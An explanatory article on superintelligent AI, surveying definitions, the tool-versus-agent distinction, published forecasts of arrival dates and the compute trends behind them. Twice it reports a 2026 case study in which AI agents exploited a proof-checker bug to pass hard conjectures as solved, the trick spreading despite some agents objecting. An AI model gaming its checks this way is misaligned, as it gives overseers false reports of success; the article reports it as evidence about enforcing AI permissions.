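# Superintelligent AI: when it may arrive and whether it would serve as a tool or act as an agent

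## What is a superintelligent system, and what separates a tool from an agent?

Superintelligent AI, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to improve its own design could set off an "intelligence explosion", and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence*. In *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues describe human-level AI as a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organizations, and ask what might follow it.

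People who expect superintelligence disagree about when it will arrive and what role it will have. It might be a tool, which produces an output on request and leaves the choice of goals and actions to people, or an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. A further question is whether an early or sudden arrival would favour one role over the other. Writers easily misunderstand each other on this question because they attach different meanings to "AGI", "agent", "autonomy" and "timeline".

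### Definitions of superintelligence

In his book, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance across "virtually all domains of interest". Elsewhere he compares it with the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019), a computer scientist and critic of Bostrom's, quotes this second wording and remarks that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Neither version makes clear how large the margin must be, or whether the comparison is with one gifted person or with everything that people can do together. The difference between the last two is large, since a research institute routinely solves problems that no member of its staff could solve alone.

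Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as capable as the median person across most cognitive tasks. (Other writers set the bar at top experts, so two people who give the same date for AGI may have quite different machines in mind.) An artificial superintelligence (ASI), as Genewein and colleagues use the term, outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of years of expert work. An ASI would reliably do better than that group in a year or less.

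The imagined experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because people with better tools get more done and the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a large enough group could build an ASI and hand it the problem, so no machine would ever qualify. Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition by obsolescence, under which a system becomes an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the result. They rejected it partly because it wrongly suggests that people would have nothing left to do, when somebody would still have to put the system to worthwhile use. A single ASI could consist of millions of copies working in parallel, much as companies today run many copies of one large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots.

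Beyond ASI lies a theoretical limit, universal AI. It rests on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of the DeepMind report, formalized in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. An environment that needs one more bit counts half as much, so simpler environments count more. Hutter's mathematical agent, AIXI, attains the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but increasingly strong systems could approach it.

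Genewein and colleagues use the score for orientation and do not try to calculate it for real systems. It lets them treat intelligence as a continuum with a known upper end and no natural break at the human level. AGI and ASI are then names for regions of that continuum, with borders set by convention. Even an ASI would have limits. For example, it could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require exhaustively searching a game tree too large for any very advanced computer.

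### Narrow systems and uneven ability

The definition of superintelligence has to include breadth, as Wilks explains, because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, are both superhuman at their tasks, but neither is a superintelligence because neither can do much else.

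Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems on two scales, performance and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarize the performance levels as "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" above all humans. On this scheme, AlphaGo is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The DeepMind report's definition of ASI is stricter than "Superhuman", because the system must outperform large groups of experts, not just each individual expert.

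Real systems do not progress through these levels evenly across skills. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that AI can handle 200 languages or defeat every human at Go yet fall short in other areas, and they doubt that there will be a definite "AGI moment". The online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's book, noted that a machine that at least equalled a person at every skill would by then be far better at many of them, and might look less "human-level" than "very super-human". The unevenness has since become more striking. Genewein and colleagues list AI results for 2026 that include a proof from OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, but they judge current models not yet general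 enough to count as AGI.

This makes any threshold hard to date. If "virtually all tasks" is meant strictly, ASI arrives only when machines acquire the slowest skills, and a forecaster thinking of average ability across tasks will give an earlier date. The DeepMind bar is also impractical to test directly, because each question would occupy tens of thousands of experts for ten years. Most existing tests compare machines with people and give little information once machines outscore people. Genewein and colleagues accept that people might have an ASI without recognizing it, particularly if they gave it only mundane work.

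### Agency as a matter of degree

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition is too broad to separate tools from agents, because it includes thermostats. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower idea, in which an agent acts to achieve goals, and they break agency into three components, each of which a system can have to varying degrees.

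Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the range of things a system can do to the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but cannot affect anything. Goal-directedness, the least obvious component, means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers arbitrarily make one class count double. An LLM trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed in this sense either. Companies usually add goal-directedness afterwards by training the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

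Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed question-answering system, Scientist AI, relies on that claim. Their argument is about greatly reducing a component, though, and seldom about removing it entirely. An LLM that only answers questions still acts on the world through the people who read the answers, so Genewein and colleagues class it as an agent whose actions consist of text.

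"Tool" and "agent" are therefore best understood as two ends of a range. In *From Prompts to Context* (2026), an AI at the tool end handles bounded subtasks under tight instructions, while one at the other end receives a high-level goal and plans the work itself. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes the move from tool to agent as a shift in control, in which the user supplies less input, the developers write less of the code, and people cede more of the decisions to the system.

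### From question-answerer to agent

The same model can serve as a tool or act as an agent. Suppose the manager of an office building asks an LLM how to lower the electricity bill. The LLM serves as a tool if it only lists suggestions and the manager decides which to follow, if any.

Now suppose an engineer writes a program around the model. The program keeps a record of everything that happens and includes it in each new prompt, which gives the system a memory. When the model writes a command, the program sends it to the software that runs the heating and lighting, then adds the result to the record. Every prompt begins with the same goal, which is to keep the monthly bill below a certain sum. The program calls the model repeatedly, with no person involved between calls. The system reads the meters, turns the heating down at night, finds a tenant's complaint in the record the next morning,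 and tries to save on lighting instead.

Nobody has retrained the model, and each call still takes in text and returns text, as it did when the manager asked the question. Of the three components, the model's intelligence is unchanged, while access to the building software has given the system more means to act. The goal-directedness comes from the standing goal together with the memory, since a system needs some persistent state to retain a goal. Bengio and colleagues note that the method works even on a model that was never trained to follow instructions. The prompt states the goal, and the model continues with what a person who had that goal would plausibly write. They say their own non-agentic design could be turned into an agent this way, among others, by a user acting on purpose or by accident.

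The words "tool" and "agent" describe a whole system and not the model inside it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as compound software that includes one or more models. A company that releases a model to answer questions has not permanently fixed its role, because a customer can build a program around it that lets it act as an agent. The model's ability still matters, because a weak model in the same program would lose track of the task or break something, and whoever was running it would soon switch it off.

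### Capability, design and authority

The building system's capability, design and authority are easy to confuse. Its capability is what it can do. Its design is how the engineer built it, including whether it stops to ask before it changes a setting. Its authority is what the manager permits it to do. Here, "role" means design and authority together, and "autonomy" means how much a system may do before a person must decide or approve.

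Feng and colleagues show how much a system's design can vary while its capability stays the same. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The request, model, software tools and computer stay the same across five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. These are sketches of possible products, not an experiment.

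| User's role | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they share the tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work and asks for the user's preferences; the user can pause it but may be unable to take over |
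| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when the consequences are serious |
| Observer | The agent works alone; the user watches and can shut it down in an emergency |

Systems with the same capability and design can still differ in authority. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil compare an AI system to an employee who is fully able to do a job but must ask before doing it. They grade what a system can do on one five-step scale and what the company allows it to do on another. The capability grade limits how much permission a system can have, and the company picks a level within that limit based on the risk and whether people can undo a mistake. A program that commits changes to a code repository can have more freedom than one that sends commands to a chemical plant, because engineers can reverse the code change. Zheng and colleagues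 expect most applications to stay at the lower three levels, where people carry out the work, decide on it or supervise it.

Morris and colleagues separate the scales less cleanly. They rank AI roles from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that they tie the higher roles to progress towards AGI. The two views are compatible if greater capability makes more roles possible and people choose among them. A highly capable system could then still serve as a tool.

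However, choosing how much authority to give a system only matters if the system stays within it. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers. Permission levels like ExxonMobil's depend on enforcement, which becomes harder as systems become more capable.

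### Date of arrival and transition speed

Strictly, a "timeline" is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive. Bengio and colleagues use the word this way when they discuss how soon AI agents might become powerful enough to escape control. Some writers also use it for the pace of events after human-level AI, but the time between human-level AI and superintelligence is better called transition speed or takeoff speed. Genewein and colleagues separate the two ideas. They examine progress beyond AGI without assuming when AGI will arrive, and they leave open whether the transformation afterwards would take months or decades.

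The date of superintelligence is the date of AGI plus the length of the transition, so forecasters can agree on when superintelligence will arrive but disagree about when AGI will arrive and how long the transition will take. Suppose two forecasters expect superintelligence in 2050, but one expects AGI in 2030 and the other in 2049. In the first case, people would have twenty years with human-level systems to try out designs and revise what they permit, compared with one year in the second.

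The measured speed of the transition from AGI to superintelligence also depends on how AGI is defined. A forecaster who defines AGI by the median person will report a longer transition than one who defines it by top experts, even if both expect the same sequence of machines.

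## When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

Published forecasts for very capable AI range from 2027 to the twenty-second century. Much of this spread exists because forecasters have dated different milestones, most of them versions of human-level AI. Few surveys include a question about when superintelligence itself will arrive.

The longest series of surveys began in 2016 and covers researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues. Its third round, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), drew 2,778 responses. A Hungarian press article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports the results of the fourth round, which was held in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the views, as of April and May 2026, of a standing panel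 that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews the forecasts of company leaders and of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes its staff's forecasts. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* covered the group's December 2025 model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave later figures in August 2026, as did Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November.

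| Forecasters and date | Milestone | Median, or chance given | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | AI Impacts |
| Same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | None stated | AI Impacts |
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 | None reported | Portfolio |
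| Same survey | Every occupation, as above | 2098 | None reported | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | It happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AGI on a four-part definition that includes robotics | 2033 | None stated | 80,000 Hours |
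| Company leaders, January 2025 | AGI, without a clear definition | 2 to 5 years away | None stated | 80,000 Hours |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 | None reported | The Independent |
| Three AI Futures Project staff, August 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Lifland and colleagues |
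| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Same post | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |

### What the surveys actually date

Only the December 2025 model in this table gives a date for superintelligence. The milestone in the first row is already a demanding standard for "human-level" AI, since a machine that beat every worker at every task would be far above the median person. It still differs from superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because the machine would not have to outperform large groups of experts and the question does not exclude manual work. An AI could design a better power station than any team of engineers and still not meet the milestone because no robot could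 fix a leaking tap.

Metaculus's definition has a similar problem. 80,000 Hours calls it too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, and too lax because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work but adds a price limit of five times the cost of human labour. The institute also asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when a company builds it. The median expert gives an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100, and the median year if that happens is 2050. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, which gives about a 60% chance by that year, so the overall chance reaches 50%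 between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the panel's separate medians need not describe any one person's view.

Small changes in a question's wording can move forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, and in the next round the gap was 56 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents may imagine people will always prefer a human priest, or may not have thought hard about the question. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest survey do not know the reason for the gap.

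Two forecasts from 2023 are hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, but the pooled forecast was a 50% chance that it could do every task by 2047.

Survey results also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The December 2024 round has the opposite bias, because the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10%.

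The headline years also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. In 2023 half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave their chances for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/N) · Σ Fᵢ(t), summed over all N respondents

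Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to arrival by year t, F(t) is the average across respondents, and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If one of two respondents were certain of 2035 and the other of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for the sixty-five years in between. The year 2047 therefore describes the pooled sample and may not be any respondent's best guess. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

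### Adding the transition

Forecasting superintelligence also requires estimating how long it would take to arrive once machines could do every task better than people. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of its survey respondents to assume machines had reached that point and estimate how soon they would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers from the 282 who responded were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty.

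A straight line between those two points reaches 50% after about 24 years, which is the early 2070s if counted from 2047. No respondent gave this date, and medians from separate questions do not strictly add up, but the sum shows why quoting 2047 as the year of superintelligence is misleading. An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), also put human-level AI around 2040 to 2050 and treated the step to superintelligence as a separate question.

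Researchers disagree about whether the transition would be fast. AI Impacts asked 299 of them to assess the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought this was unlikely or quite unlikely, and the rest thought the chances were about even.

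The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about superintelligence in an online poll between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports some of the results. About 21% expected superintelligence in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25 years, while 6% believed it already existed. The sample is too small to be strong evidence. The poll's most useful result may be that 22% thought AGI had already arrived, where AGI was defined as matching a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts place that milestone around 2050.

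### People in the industry

AI company leaders give much earlier dates than the surveys. According to the Romanian article *Anul în care inteligența artificială va prelua controlul planetei*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about AI outperforming people in almost all cognitive fields by the end of the decade, and Elon Musk has talked about AI exceeding the combined intelligence of all humans around 2030. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In October, NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reported that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, thinks superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, though he also stressed how uneven AI's abilities still are.

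Company leaders have a reason to exaggerate because their firms need investors, but they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours therefore gives their views some weight and guesses that progress will lag their predictions, perhaps by only a few years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts in its first rounds fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

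### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again within twenty months. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence within the year. According to The Independent, the group then considered 2027 the most likely year for this to happen. At the end of December 2025, its new model's forecast for superintelligence was 2034. Kokotajlo's own prediction was "around 2030", and he said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

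Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because new models were handling longer programming tasks than the group had expected. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder must succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but the performance of the new model Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded him that one-year tasks would be enough. By August his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

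Lifland and colleagues made their largest revision on 10 November 2026. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, such as a pause agreed by companies or ordered by governments. They made the revision mainly because METR, an independent evaluation organization, estimated in a report that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to.

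The group's dates of 2027, 2034 and 2027 refer to different things, so they do not show a return to its original forecast. The first is the most likely year for a scenario, the second is a model's date for superintelligence, and the third is a date for AI that can take over AI research. Kokotajlo has also pointed out that his team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario appeared. For a single milestone, the automated coder, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each moved about two years earlier between the December model and August. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement by Lifland that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on his blog, thezvi.

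One of the group's simpler methods shows why the medians move so easily. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a constant rate:

months to automated coder = D · log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

In August, Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 when an automated coder has arrived, and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as Lifland and colleagues derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date becomes November 2027. If the doubling time stays at 5 months but current uplift is only 1.2, the date moves to spring 2029.

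Both inputs are hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 4, while an earlier METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR suspected that range was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A forecaster can shift the median by a year or more without changing the method.

The forecasters' stated ranges allow for this better than their medians do. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070, so most of the later news fell well within his range. The exception was the size of the AI-driven speed-up that METR's figures implied three months later. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. If METR is right, this was a failure of the model.

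The group had been encouraged in August because three different methods gave similar dates. By November it was testing explanations for why its model had been wrong, and it could not settle on one. Agreement between methods is weak evidence when they share assumptions about how progress continues. The November forecast also uses several methods. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and a version of the full model gives February 2027. Lifland and colleagues warn that the post was published quickly and may contain modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. The revisions are a reason to treat 2027 as a serious possibility and to distrust any forecast that depends on the exact year.

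### Patel's change of mind and the sceptics

Other writers shortened their forecasts at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI and a lower bar than DeepMind's.

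Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 they were producing hundreds of research results. He thinks AI research will follow the same course because it also rewards persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields. He expects that once AI matches the best human researchers, many years of progress will happen in one.

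The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, doubts that success at proofs extends that far. He sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI companies do not need them to. Mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of settled conjectures is a poor substitute for it, but a company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model. This answers Ord only for the part of AI research that consists of well-defined problems. It leaves open how much depends on choosing the right problem, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste and treats as central to its forecast.

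Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revisions but not their size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the expected case. He argues that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can produce very different dates. His scepticism is mild by earlier standards, since he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

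The wider research community is more doubtful. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough, according to Playtech. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent, but his remark was about the April 2025 scenario and does not address the newer evidence.

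The two AI Impacts surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's spring panel, the Cybernews poll and the Metaculus figure from February all predate METR's report of 5 November 2026. The December 2024 answers were nearly two years old by then. The expert panel's median of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 are therefore based on different evidence as well as different milestones, and nobody yet knows how much the gap will narrow when the panel next answers the question.

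### Who has been right so far?

One way to choose between these groups is to compare their track records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several of them against roughly 18 months of progress, up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd judges that someone who took company leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done well.

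Benjamin Todd reports that some of his own forecasts of AI progress were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panelists' forecasts, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He attributes these errors partly to doubt in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which often led him to forecast midway between the old trend and the new one.

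Forecasts of how long a task AI could complete with 80% success also fell behind. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR recorded 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The median respondent to the December 2024 survey of AI researchers expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven Millennium problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Todd, who had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, notes that the proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations, still awaits formal validation, which could take several years. The expert panel did somewhat better. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025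 its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts. Its creators estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But revenue has been higher than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

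Forecasts were already tending to be too slow before Todd's 18 months. 80,000 Hours points out that in 2022 AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could certainly do so by 2024. According to Portfolio, the forecast date for AI to do every task has also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest. A group that keeps revising in one direction has probably been reacting too slowly to the evidence. Metaculus is a partial exception, since its median date rose by two years in the year before February 2026.

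Even so, 18 months is a short test, and AI progressed unusually fast during it. Anyone who predicted fast progress would score well in such a period, even if their reasons were bad. If AI had returned to its slower pre-2024 trend, the superforecasters might now look right. The questions are also related, because the same model improvements raise scores in both mathematics and programming, so ten successful predictions of this kind may be little more evidence than one. Todd assessed some of his own informal statements, too, and several of the forecasts for the end of 2026 were still open when he wrote.

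Benchmarks and revenue are also indirect evidence about superintelligence. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, so those who underestimated test scores did not underestimate everything. Nobody has a record of predicting the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, because it has not happened. In January 2025, company leaders expected AGI in two to five years. If it could take up to three times as long, following Todd's rule for such forecasts, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2040, and the transition to superintelligence would still be to come.

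## What could bring superintelligence sooner or later?

AI developers have had more computing power, more money and better algorithms every year for the past decade, and those trends are fairly easy to project. How much more capable these resources will make AI systems is harder to predict. The largest uncertainty is whether AI systems will speed up the research that improves them, because a strong enough effect could shorten the wait for superintelligence from decades to a few years.

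### Growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues start from three growth rates. For six decades, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year. Over the last decade, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Algorithms have improved as well, so that each year developers need only about a third as much computing power to reach the same performance. The three effects multiply:

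1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this product down to ten. It is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. A company with ten times the effective compute can do work that would have taken ten times as many chips with last year's algorithms.

The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing power behind the largest training runs. The figure for algorithms is less certain. It comes partly from research that tracked how much computing power it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A newer estimate for modern models is a sixfold yearly improvement, which would raise the total to about 22. Over ten years, that change would make the final figure about a thousand times larger.

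If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. For every copy of an AI system that a company can run today, it could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

Spending cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for ten years, because a company that now spends $10 billion on hardware would by then be spending about $95 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year. If spending stayed flat, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply what a dollar of computing can do by 4.5 each year. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious figure of at least four. At four times a year, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Since 2023, the prices that AI companies charge for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to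 13 a year depending on the estimate, though competition explains part of the fall.

Flat spending would therefore slow progress but not stop it. Effective compute takes three years to grow a thousandfold if it increases tenfold a year, and about five years if it increases fourfold a year. The real delay might be longer, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power.

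Falling costs alone would not produce superintelligence, but they would make today's abilities so cheap that almost anyone could buy the kind of computation OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem for a few dollars. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization" and think some degree of it is highly plausible even if the best models stop improving.

### Why more compute need not mean proportionally more ability

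If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, then growing effective compute tenfold a year produces the same gain each year. With flat spending, effective compute would grow only fourfold a year, and the yearly gain would fall to about 60% of what it was, because a fourfold increase is about 0.6 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. If ability instead grew in direct proportion to effective compute, it would increase tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues think the truth could be either of these or anything in between.

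Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power that goes into it. These laws have predicted results well over limited ranges, but the curves eventually flatten, and some simple versions have failed. Nobody can be sure that a curve fitted to today's models will hold for a system with a million times the resources.

Ability also has no natural unit. A model that improves from 50% to 90% on an exam can gain only ten more points, however much better it becomes. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can keep rising after models have mastered the easier tests. But a ten-point gain on this index does not correspond to any fixed gain in scientific or economic usefulness, so doubling the number of points gained each year may not produce twice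 as many discoveries.

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which developers could follow at the same time. The most direct is scaling up what already works in human-level systems, such as by using larger training runs and more computing time for each problem. This requires large amounts of money, chips and electricity, which take years to build up. High-quality training data may also run out, although systems might learn instead from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Larger models also cost more to run, so falling prices for older models would matter less if most valuable work required the largest ones. Genewein and colleagues still think the current pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand.

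A second possibility is a new method that does something current models cannot, or does what they already do with far less computing power. Such a breakthrough could suddenly bring superintelligence closer. It could also be necessary, in which case scaling alone would never get there. Just over half of the researchers in October's Cybernews poll thought that even AGI still needed a breakthrough. Nobody can predict when one will come, and the last decade offers little guidance, because most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small improvements and few came from breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs.

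Superintelligence might also emerge from a large collective of AI systems, none of which is superintelligent alone, in the way that a company can build an aircraft that no employee could build. Cheap computing would supply the members. The difficulty is getting them to work together, since some steps have to wait for others. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a job by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

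1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence (f = 0.9), even a million copies cannot make the job more than ten times faster. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are poor at checking each other. In the group of mathematical agents described earlier, a trick for fooling the proof checker spread quickly even though some agents objected.

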